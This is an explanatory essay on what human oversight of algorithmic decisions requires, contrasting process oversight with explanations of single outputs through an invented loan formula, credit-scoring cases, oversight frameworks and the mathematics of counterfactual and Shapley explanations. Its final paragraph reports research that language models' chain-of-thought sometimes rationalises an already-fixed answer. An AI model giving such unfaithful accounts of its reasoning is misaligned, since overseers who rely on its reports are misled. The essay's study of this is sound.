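# What human oversight of algorithmic decisions requires: overseeing the process or explaining the output

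## The question, with a refused loan as the example

An algorithmic decision system is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation about a person, together with the people and rules that turn that result into a decision. Lenders use such systems to decide who gets credit, employers to sort job applications, public agencies to allocate benefits, and hospitals to set priorities for treatment. The results are sometimes wrong, and debate about how to rely on them responsibly has centred on two requirements. One is process oversight, in which people monitor the design, testing and use of a system across many cases and have the power to change or stop it. The other is an explanation of the output, an account of why the system returned a particular result. An organisation can have either without the other. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether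 it needs one or both before acting on the system's results.

### From records to a decision

A lender starts with records from the application form and from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's payment histories and sells reports on them. A model takes these records as inputs and returns an output, usually a number. The model may be a formula that somebody wrote by hand or a program that a computer fitted to thousands of past loans. A rule or a person then acts on the output. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) describes a case in which an algorithm calculates an applicant's credit score and a bank employee, who receives it as a recommendation, grants or refuses the credit.

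A score of 40 leads to a refusal only if someone has set a cutoff above 40, although computer scientists sometimes call the score itself a decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) points out that even fully automatic use of a prediction assumes a decision rule, such as a threshold. The rule often depends on more than the prediction. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023), Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz give the example of a bank that considers the interest rate and its business strategy along with the probability of repayment. Two banks could therefore buy the same model and treat the same applicant differently. For this reason, the paper argues that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the whole decision system, not the model inside it.

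The same paper notes that the people who build a model and the people who use it to make decisions often work in different departments or companies. The company that develops and supplies a system is its provider, and the company that makes decisions with it is its deployer. In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA supplies a score that banks, telephone companies and retailers use. Since March 2026 that score has been the sum of points for twelve criteria, on a scale from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA describes it as one of several kinds of data that banks consult. By this description, SCHUFA produces an output and the bank makes the decision. However, the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that scoring is itself an automated decision where the score is decisive for whether a person gets a contract, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German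 consumer organisations.

In July 2025 the American student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by the Massachusetts Attorney General, whose *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how the company handled applications. Earnest denies the allegations. According to the document, applications passed through up to three stages. In the first two, "knockout rules" refused anyone who missed a fixed requirement. Until June 2023 one such rule turned away applicants without at least a green card, before anybody had assessed their ability to repay. A model then produced a score, with a recommendation to approve or refuse and an interest rate. Until 2018 underwriters could in practice override the recommendation, with no written policy on when to do so and no consistent way of recording it. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.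 Someone who examined only Earnest's model would have missed both the knockout rule and the overrides. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) make the general point that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions of the people around it.

### Why the reasons can be hard to find

Some models are easy to follow. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, gives the example of a decision tree for credit, a branching series of tests on income, employment, credit history and loan amount. Anyone can trace the path from an applicant's details to the result. A system is opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to intelligible reasons, even if they can inspect its code. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026)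 distinguishes two degrees of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if it has too many connections and numerical weights for even a competent engineer to work through them all, and opaque in principle if nobody, developer or user, can understand it. Systems that learn from data tend to be opaque in practice because of their size, and are often opaque in principle because they form their own patterns from the data instead of following rules that a person wrote.

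Writers also use "opacity" for obstacles that have little to do with mathematics. Cobbe and colleagues list companies that conceal details for commercial reasons, readers who lack the technical training to follow them, and organisations that present information badly or in such quantity that nobody can use it. They add their own category, "unwitting opacity", in which the people in charge never thought to record how they chose the data or why they set the threshold where they did. Keeping those records would prevent much of this last kind of opacity, whatever type of model is used.

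Scholars disagree about how much opacity is unavoidable. Douglas accepts that more complex models tend to be more accurate, and that an organisation therefore gives up some performance when it insists on a model people can follow. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this loss varies and is often small. They also stress that an organisation chooses its algorithm, and so chooses how opaque its decisions will be. A lender that cites its model's complexity as an excuse is therefore citing the result of its own choice. They argue that even a lender with the most inscrutable model can disclose what the system is designed to achieve and what data went into it.

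Even a lender's own staff can be unable to explain an opaque model's decisions. Earnest used a model to generate reasons for refusal letters, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General, an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had led to a refusal, without any insight into that model.

### One refusal, two faults

The two requirements come apart most clearly in a small invented case, which needs no opaque model at all. A lender computes

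score = 2 × income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments

and approves every application that scores 50 or more. An applicant has an income of 30,000 euros, and her file shows two missed payments. Her score is 2 × 30 − 10 × 2 = 40, so the lender refuses her. But one of those missed payments belongs to someone else. On a correct file her score would be 2 × 30 − 10 × 1 = 50, and she would have the loan.

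The formula worked as its designers intended, but a record is wrong. Suppose the lender explains the output by telling the applicant that income added 60 points, two missed payments took away 20, and the total fell 10 short. The applicant knows she missed only one payment, so she can spot the error. A loan officer who only checks the output may miss it and confirm the refusal, because the sum still comes to 40. This kind of case review, in which a person looks at one output and has the power to override it, catches the error only if the officer checks the file against its sources or asks the applicant.

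The explanation also has to name the right factor. With an income of 35,000 euros, the same applicant would have scored 50 despite the false record, so a letter giving "insufficient income" as the reason would be true in one sense. But she would then check her payslips, which are in order, rather than the false record. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that Earnest's employees picked reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the model's factors, and that they picked another reason when the real one was missing.

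Wrong records of this kind are common enough to matter. In a study released in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked a nationally representative sample of consumers to check their credit reports and dispute any errors they found. One in five had at least one report corrected, often with no effect on their score. For 5%, the errors were serious enough that they might have affected whether the person got credit or on what terms. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026) still relies on these old figures, and it lists "mixed files", which contain information about other people, among today's errors. The FTC's researchers calculated an error rate by looking across many cases, but they needed each participant to read their own file to find the individual errors.

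Finding the error does not guarantee a remedy. ProPublica (2026) reported on Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit score fell by roughly 85 points because her file included her former husband's $240,000 student loan. She knew exactly what was wrong and had a letter from the loan's account manager to prove it. After she complained to the federal regulator, all three national credit bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers, and in January 2026 she sued them. The people who handle such disputes have little time for each one. In 2021 TransUnion, one of the three bureaus, had 171 workers for disputes over 38 million items, or more than 220,000 items per worker. The company says it has since added staff.

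The imaginary lender also has a second fault. Among applicants who would have repaid, it refuses members of one group more often than members of another. A refused member of the first group asks for an explanation and receives an accurate one that lists her income, her missed payments, the total and the threshold. It doesn't compare her with anyone else, so she can't learn from it that the lender makes this mistake more often with people like her. To see that, someone has to collect many decisions, sort them by group and compare how often the refusals were mistaken. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight that corrects single outputs from oversight that works on data gathered over days or weeks, and its example of the latter is monitoring fairness between groups.

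Earnest had a related fault. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and that the company never tested its models for such effects. The allegation concerns approval rates and loan terms, which is a different measure from wrongful refusals. An honest letter to a refused applicant could have named the college's default rate as a reason. The applicant might then have suspected a racial disparity, but a suspicion based on one input falls short of evidence of a pattern.

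Reviewing only a system's overall performance has the opposite weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that someone who does this "sees individual harm late". One false payment record barely changes any average. The lender could close the gap between the groups and still refuse the applicant whose file contains the error. Correcting her file could likewise leave the gap as it was.

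### Who asks, and the possible answers

Three parties have a stake in whether the lender relies on its score responsibly, but they want to know different things. The loan officer sees a score of 40 and must decide whether to follow it. The risk is overreliance, which means following an output when it is wrong. The officer might need only evidence that the system is usually right, or might need the reasons for this score.

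The applicant is the decision subject, the person the lender is deciding about. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that work on human oversight has centred on the operator, when it also matters whether the person on the receiving end of a consequential decision can understand, question and reshape it. Decision subjects often want more than an account of how their score was calculated. SCHUFA presents its new score as one that consumers can recalculate for themselves, yet vzbv collected complaints about it between March and May 2026. The cases are ones advisers found striking, so they don't show how common such complaints are. Some people could not find out which factors had lowered their score. Others objected to the factors themselves, like the consumer who asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" That consumer was asking for a justification,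 an account of why the decision is correct, which a table of points cannot provide. A lender can explain an output perfectly without having a good justification for the decision.

The public and the regulators who act for it want to know whether the lender decides well across all applicants. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this requires different disclosures from those that help an individual. They propose treating uneven error rates between groups as a warning sign that would require the lender to justify the pattern or reveal more about its system.

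There are four possible answers to the main question. The first is that overseeing the process is enough. On this view, an organisation may act on outputs that nobody can explain, as long as people test the system well, watch its results and correct it. The applicant's false record is then a residual error that better data checks would make rarer. Cofone and Strandburg give this view some support by observing that restraining a self-serving decision-maker does not always require a detailed understanding of the algorithm.

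Others hold that an explanation is necessary. Goetze (2023), in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that those who build and deploy a system should make themselves available to explain its decisions, and should replace the system if they cannot explain them. On this view, high accuracy does not remove the duty, because an accurate system still makes errors and somebody has to answer for them.

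A third position is that oversight requires both reviewing the process and explaining the output, and the two faults in the loan example are the simplest argument for it. Cobbe and colleagues want records that allow review of individual decisions and of the process as a whole. They warn against leaving applicants to do the checking, since people often have little choice about submitting to these systems. The Earnest settlement also combines the two. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the settlement's terms include annual testing for disparities between groups and the use of interpretable models for refusal notices.

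In the remaining answer, the requirement depends on the system's role. Douglas would let software decide alone only if people can interpret the model, and would use opaque models only to support human decision-makers, for example by prompting them to consider a neglected factor or showing them how colleagues decided similar cases. Douglas also opposes automating any decision that rests on a prediction of what a person will do, such as whether they will default on a car loan. By that standard, the imaginary lender should not leave the decision to its formula, even though the arithmetic is easy to check.

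## What counts as human oversight

People use "human oversight" to describe both a loan officer rereading one refused application and a regulator taking a product off the market. Both may reduce the harm a system does, but they examine and can change different things. After a 2025 seminar in Germany, Gaube and colleagues, twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, drew up a working definition that covers both.

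### A working definition

On this definition, human oversight is a deliberate activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks" from using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when their professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law calls for it. Organisations often divide this work among several people. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

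"Deliberate" rules out oversight by accident. A nurse who happens to notice a strange result helps, but the hospital has oversight only if it has assigned someone to look for strange results and trained them to do it. "Distributed" means people can share the job. An operator might watch single outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases and developers study the system's behaviour over time. Each needs a clearly assigned task. In a worked example about hiring software, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave problems to the other.

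Monitoring means comparing the system's behaviour with a benchmark, such as an expected error rate, a legal standard or professional norms. Intervening covers anything from correcting one output to stopping the system or retraining the model. To intervene, a person needs the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to act on it.

One example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans. It highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist then reads the scan and makes the diagnosis. Oversight of such a tool can meet three increasingly demanding standards. The first is handover, in which the radiologist takes over when the tool fails or can't handle a scan, for instance because the patient moved and blurred the image. The second is error detection, which is harder because the tool may give no sign of trouble. It might assign a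 low probability to a scan that shows a real bleed, and the radiologist has to notice and overrule it. The third is synergy, in which the radiologist rejects the tool's wrong outputs and accepts its right ones so consistently that the two together do better than either would alone. A radiologist who catches every one of the tool's errors could still fall short of synergy if she also overrules it too often when it is right.

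Harm reduction is a sensible measure of effectiveness but hard to apply, because the hospital has to estimate how many patients would have been harmed without the overseer. If the tool rarely errs, even an excellent radiologist will prevent little harm.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. For the head-scan tool they look roughly like this:

| Layer | Who oversees | What they watch | What they can do |
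|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan | The output for one patient | Ignore or override the output, correct the report |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Recurring errors, declining performance, bias against particular patient groups | Retrain the tool, change the workflow, restrict or suspend use |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit trails, incident reports, patients' claims | Order retraining, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

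The layers describe roles, and one person can fill several. For example, a radiologist might override the tool for one patient, which corrects an output, and also report that it keeps missing the same kind of bleed, which provides evidence for the systemic layer.

### Checking cases and checking the process

The real-time layer is mostly case review. The systemic and compliance layers are part of process oversight, which also includes designing and testing a system before anyone uses it. The layers don't fit these two categories exactly, since a compliance officer may start from a single patient's complaint, but they fit closely enough to show why case review and process oversight need separate names.

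Human oversight in choosing an algorithm can conflict with human review of its recommendations. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) describes a public employment service with two kinds of decision-maker. A strategic decision-maker chooses an algorithm to serve a social goal, such as lower unemployment. Practical decision-makers, the advisers, then review its recommendations one job seeker at a time. If the advisers can change whatever they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result. Capping the share of recommendations that advisers may change only partly solves this problem. The paper proves that in some cases the strategic decision-maker still picks the wrong algorithm by failing to allow for what the advisers will do.

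For example, suppose an agency's algorithm recommends 200 of 1,000 job seekers for training, half of them women. Ten advisers review 100 files each, and each adviser withdraws two women's places and gives them to two men. Each adviser has changed only 4 recommendations in 100, and each change may look reasonable in its own file. But the agency now trains 80 women and 120 men, an imbalance that an adviser who sees only her own 100 files cannot notice.

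Debates about oversight go wrong when people do not say which activity they mean. Evidence that tired clerks miss errors in single files is a reason to doubt case review, but it gives little reason to doubt that a team of statisticians could find a biased threshold. Similarly, a regulator who has audited a lender's error rates has not shown that anyone will read an applicant's file properly. Specialists also differ on which activities to include. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), concentrates on real-time oversight, because a person can then still intervene before an output takes effect. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that audits and design reviews are forms of oversight, but use "human oversight" for what people do while a system is operating.

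Overseers may not know what their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. Afterwards, they said they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their role.

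### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that four conditions are each necessary, and together sufficient, for a human overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The invented applicant who scored 40 was refused a loan because her file contained someone else's missed payment. A loan officer who reviews the refusal can fail her by lacking any one of these conditions.

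Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the risk. An officer lacks only causal power if she has called the credit bureau, knows that the payment is not the applicant's and wants to reverse the refusal, but her override button does nothing. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", a term they also apply to workplaces that disregard the overseer's actions by default. The EDPS describes a similar case in Poland, where from 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Besides this limit on their causal power, many advisers had too much work and too little training.

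Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Here the officer has a working override, pays attention and means well, but her screen shows only the score and the cutoff, so she has no reason to suspect a problem with the file. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool that estimates the risk of severe partner violence, and sometimes followed its output uncritically.

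Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available actions and carry it out. An officer who lacks only self-control has found the false record and decided to reverse the refusal, but after ten hours of confirming files she clicks "confirm" out of habit. According to Sterz and colleagues, self-control can be undermined by severe lack of sleep, intoxication and work so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The EDPS gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. If she could have watched the road but chose not to, she had self-control but lacked the right intentions. If the job was too monotonous for anybody to stay alert, she lacked self-control, and much of the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

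An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks while giving due weight to the interests of everyone involved. The officer who lacks only fitting intentions knows that the record is wrong and could easily correct the decision, but she confirms the refusal because her bonus depends on the number of files she closes. The EDPS sees this failure in Robodebt, an Australian system that compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff could in theory understand and override its results, but management rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. These targets were enough to turn reviewers away from their task, even without any wish to harm claimants.

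All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each a given job requires. Meeting the conditions is also different from getting good results. An officer who meets all four can still miss an error, because they require sufficient rather than perfect knowledge, and a careless officer can go a month without missing one because the system happened to make none.

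### Does an overseer need an explanation of each output?

Explanation matters to oversight because it can improve an overseer's epistemic access. If an overseer could not know enough without an explanation of each output, the two requirements would be the same, at least for case review. Sterz and colleagues make a weaker claim, treating explanations as one way to improve an overseer's knowledge, alongside training, subject expertise and tools that select which outputs to examine more closely.

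The hiring example in Gaube and colleagues shows how a warning can be enough for oversight. The software scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A separate tool alerts the hiring manager to bad audio or a high rate of transcription errors. A manager who sees the alert knows enough to ignore the score and assess the applicant herself, even though nobody has explained the score to her. In some tasks, a system can also signal its own uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system returns a set of possible answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the correct one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has more, a human chooses.

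Expertise can work in a similar way, since a radiologist can look at the scan and form her own opinion. This only helps if her opinion stays independent of the tool. Baum and Laux (2026) illustrate this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* with an intensive care doctor who, after long use of an early-warning system, has absorbed its way of identifying danger. Even when she overrides an alert, she relies partly on what she learned from the system, and she may miss the same dangers it does.

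Error rates help some overseers much more than others. If a lender knows that 5 in every 100 refusals are mistaken, that may be all a manager needs to decide whether to keep the formula or lower the cutoff. An officer reviewing 100 refusals learns that about five are probably wrong, but not which ones. To identify a refusal based on a false record, she needs information about the input, such as a warning that the name on a payment record does not match the applicant's. Sterz and colleagues note that understanding a system's input can be as crucial as understanding its output.

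An overseer needs an explanation when the risk lies in the reasons for a decision. If the officer's job is to stop refusals that rest on a factor the lender has banned, she cannot identify them from an accurate file and a low error rate. She needs a true account of what produced the score. She may also need an explanation when she has no other way to judge the output, as with a prediction that someone will default in three years' time. Epistemic access therefore requires an explanation of each output only for some risks and some overseers.

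An explanation does not guarantee that the overseer understands the system either. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that explanations tend to clarify how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when a case is beyond what the system can handle reliably. It adds that a coherent explanation can make a flawed model seem credible.

### Four hard cases

A lender's clerk has to approve every refusal before it goes out, and she approves them all. In the usual vocabulary, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, she is "in the loop" because she signs off each decision. Someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Baum and Laux argue that oversight depends on the person's causal role. The process can run without an overseer's action, but the overseer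 is prepared and able to change or stop it, whereas no refusal goes out without the clerk's approval. A clerk who clicks "approve" without judging anything is part of the process and does not oversee it.

Her approval rate alone does not prove this, because a careful clerk would also approve every file in a week when none contained errors. The lender could test whether she would stop a faulty file by adding some with known errors to her pile. Baum and Laux accept that one person can be both gate and switch, but they warn that someone who has to keep the process moving may lose the distance needed to criticise it. They recommend adding an independent overseer at another level.

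By contrast, an auditor who never sees a file, but reviews the lender's results every month and can switch the formula off, oversees the process. Baum and Laux call such oversight "asynchronous" because it corrects future decisions but not past ones. She can find the uneven refusals between groups but not the false record, so it makes little sense to call an overseer effective without saying for which risk.

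By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, a manager who understands the system thoroughly but cannot change it is a mere observer. The EDPS cites a British case from 2020, when an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower exam grades than their teachers had predicted. The exam regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Power can be indirect, though. A manager whose warnings reliably lead a technical team to act plays a real part in distributed oversight, but the right to send warnings is another pseudo-option if nobody reads them.

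The definitions disagree most about an appeals officer who reverses wrongful refusals after applicants complain. By then an applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy. The real-time layer in Gaube and colleagues covers interventions made before harm occurs, so it excludes this officer, but Sterz and colleagues explicitly include the reversal of faulty decisions. She does review cases, because she examines individual outputs and can overturn the decisions based on them. She cannot prevent the harm, but she can reduce it by reversing a decision quickly. Her main limitation is that she sees only the people who appeal. If the lender held back every refusal until she had checked it, Baum and Laux would class her work as real-time oversight with a delay. If someone counted her reversals and found that twenty involved the same source of records, they would have evidence of a fault in the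 process.

### Accountability and meaningful human control

Oversight is something people do to reduce risk, while accountability is a relationship in which someone has to answer for what they did. Sterz and colleagues adopt Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. A chief executive may have to answer to a regulator for refusals she never monitored, while a technician may correct errors without having to justify herself to anyone. Accountability can make an overseer more attentive, but it can also discourage her from overriding outputs if she has to write a report when she overrides one and not when she confirms one.

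The four conditions also help determine who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, the officer whose override button does not work is not responsible for the refusal, although her employer might benefit from blaming her. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or organisations.

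Meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, is broader than oversight. It describes a whole arrangement of people and machines, and oversight is one activity within that arrangement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two necessary conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if those reasons or facts were different. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It got the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The imaginary lender has a similar problem. It wants to refuse people who miss payments, but its formula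 would give the applicant a score of 40 whether or not the second missed payment was hers.

The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design or use the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how, without any ill will, there may be nobody who meets both requirements. Programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same failure could occur in lending if a credit bureau's analysts know the weaknesses of a score, while the bank takes responsibility for its loans but trusts the score too much.

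Neither condition requires a person to be close to the decision. Planners can help keep automated cars under control by giving them separate lanes, so that they never encounter cyclists. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may still have the weapon under meaningful human control. The definition also requires the system to track relevant human reasons without specifying whose, and a lender and an applicant could easily disagree about whose reasons should count.

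Human oversight has become more important with AI agents, which pursue a goal through many small actions of their own. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she has to approve every reply, the agent saves her little work, but a periodic summary is too coarse to show whether it respects her commitments. They propose that she set in advance the rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer matters to her, then inspect the records afterwards and revise her instructions. The aim is for the agent to track her "distal" reasons, such as a lasting commitment to keep unpublished work confidential, as well as the immediate reason to answer a particular message.

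Tracing requires that someone understand what a system can do and what effects it may have, but not that anyone be able to explain each output. A bank could meet this requirement with an opaque model whose limits one of its managers knows well, and still be unable to tell a refused applicant why she scored 40.

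## What counts as explaining an output

To explain an output, a lender has to connect the details of an applicant's case to the result she got. A lender might instead tell a refused applicant that, across all its customers, missed payments affect the score more than anything else. This may well be true of the model's general behaviour, but if she has never missed a payment, it doesn't explain her refusal.

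When a system uses a simple formula, a general description of the formula also explains its individual outputs. Anyone who has the imaginary lender's rule (2 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments, with approval at 50) and the applicant's file can work out why she scored 40. An opaque model has no such short rule. Even the small neural network in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which predicts law students' grades from only three inputs, has 941 weights.

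One common workaround is a second, simpler model that approximates the complex one around a single case. Wachter and colleagues warn that this approximation can be accurate for that case and "arbitrarily bad" for others. Suppose an opaque model adds two points per thousand euros of income up to 35,000 and nothing beyond that. A simple model fitted around an income of 30,000 would add two points per thousand at every income. An applicant earning 30,000 who relied on it would expect an income of 60,000 to raise her score by 60 points, when the real gain is 10. The designer of the simple model has to balance accuracy, ease of understanding and the range of cases it covers.

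### Counterfactuals: the nearest approval

Wachter and colleagues propose telling the applicant what would have changed the result, without explaining the model's inner workings. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. This counterfactual explanation names the inputs behind a score and gives other values for them that would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same.

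The imaginary applicant, with an income of 30,000 euros and two missed payments on file, has at least two: an income of 35,000, or one missed payment fewer. Many other combinations also reach 50, so the method looks for the one nearest to her actual record. It searches for the altered record x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is her actual record, f(x′) is the score the model gives the altered one, y′ is the score she needs (50), and d measures the distance between the two records. The first term grows as the altered record's score gets further from 50, and the second grows as that record gets further from her real one. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ to give the first term more weight, repeating until the score is close enough to 50. The model stays fixed. Because the search can get stuck on a solution that is better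 only than those near it, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points. They keep the best result, and the others can serve as alternative explanations.

The answer depends heavily on d, since euros and missed payments have no common unit. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ, summed over all features k

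MAD stands for median absolute deviation. For income, the lender finds its applicants' median income, calculates how far each applicant's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. Suppose the MAD is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. Raising her income by €5,000 is then a distance of 5,000/10,000 = 0.5, while removing one missed payment is a distance of 1, so the explanation cites income, which has the smaller distance. At a lender whose applicants have more similar incomes, the MAD for income might be €4,000. The same raise is then a distance of 1.25, and the explanation cites the missed payment instead. Her file and the formula are the same at both lenders, so the explanation changes only because the other applicants are different. If more than half of a lender's applicants have no missed payments, the MAD for that feature is zero, the formula divides by zero,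 and the lender has to choose another scale.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce strange results, so somebody has to decide which altered records describe a possible person. For the law school network, the researchers asked what would have to change for each student to get an average predicted grade. One Black student had previous grades averaging 3.3 and an entrance exam score of 28. The first distance measure changed this student's race to −0.3, in data where 0 means White and 1 means Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the nearest record described a White student with a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at about 4. After they adjusted for how much each feature varies, the nearest record described a White student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

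A counterfactual also describes the model, not the world. The fact that a higher income would raise her score does not show that it would make her more likely to repay, or that she can change her income alone. In a more detailed file, a better-paid job might change other entries too.

### Shapley values: dividing up the score

An attribution addresses how much each input contributed to the score. A widely used method adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group has earned together. Applied to a model, it divides the gap between the applicant's score and the score of some baseline applicant among the features. The contribution of feature i is

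φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over every group of features S that leaves out i

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in the group S, and v(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The last bracket is the change in score when feature i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over all possible orders of switching the features.

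Take as a baseline someone with an income of 40,000 euros and one missed payment, who scores 70. The applicant scores 40, so there is a gap of −30 to divide. With two features there are only two orders:

| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 70 to 50, or −20 | 50 to 40, or −10 |
| Missed payments first | 60 to 40, or −20 | 70 to 60, or −10 |
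| Average | −20 | −10 |

The order makes no difference here because the lender's formula adds its parts. Suppose the lender also takes off 10 points from anyone who has both an income below 35,000 and two or more missed payments. The applicant's score falls to 30, and whichever feature is switched second triggers the penalty. Income contributes −20 in one order and −30 in the other, an average of −25. Missed payments contribute an average of −15. The method has split the penalty equally between the two features, though neither would have triggered it alone. That is a reasonable convention, but she learns nothing more from it about how the model works.

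The choice of baseline matters even more. Under the original formula, someone with the same income as the applicant and one missed payment scores 50. Compared with that person, the applicant's income contributes 0 and her missed payments contribute −10. Someone with an income of 35,000 and two missed payments also scores 50, but compared with that person, her income contributes −10 and her missed payments contribute 0. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, although the first attributes the whole shortfall to her missed payments and the second to her income. The applicant needs to know the baseline to interpret the contributions a lender reports.

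Attributions are also poor guides to a remedy. Against the baseline of 70, her income contributed twice as much as her missed payments, but correcting one missed payment is enough to get her the loan.

### What both methods take for granted

Both methods assume the file is accurate, so neither can detect that one of the missed payments is not the applicant's. At best, they direct her attention to the right entry, as the counterfactual about missed payments does but the one about income does not. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a single counterfactual may mention only facts that are correct and that the person cannot change, so they recommend offering several different ones. A lender that sends only one chooses which part of her file she is likely to check, and if it has something to hide, it can choose a true statement that directs her elsewhere.

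An applicant can also learn that a missed payment lowers their score by ten points without learning why the rule should deduct ten. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias, but they see a limited use for counterfactuals. If the nearest counterfactual changes someone's race, as it did for the Black law student, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the output depends.

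### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output. Employees of the student-loan company Earnest allegedly picked substitute reasons from a menu. If they did, those reasons were unfaithful, even if they were plausible and true of the applicants.

Anyone who can run the model can test a counterfactual. They enter an income of 35,000, keep the other inputs the same and check whether the score is 50. If it is, the counterfactual is accurate, though incomplete. They can also test a simple imitation of an opaque model by comparing its outputs with the original's on similar cases.

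Written reasons are harder to test. Many language models produce a "chain of thought", a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before giving an answer. The answer may not depend on this passage, so a loan officer who takes it for a record of how the model got there could be wrong. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence that the reasoning sometimes rationalises an answer that was already fixed.

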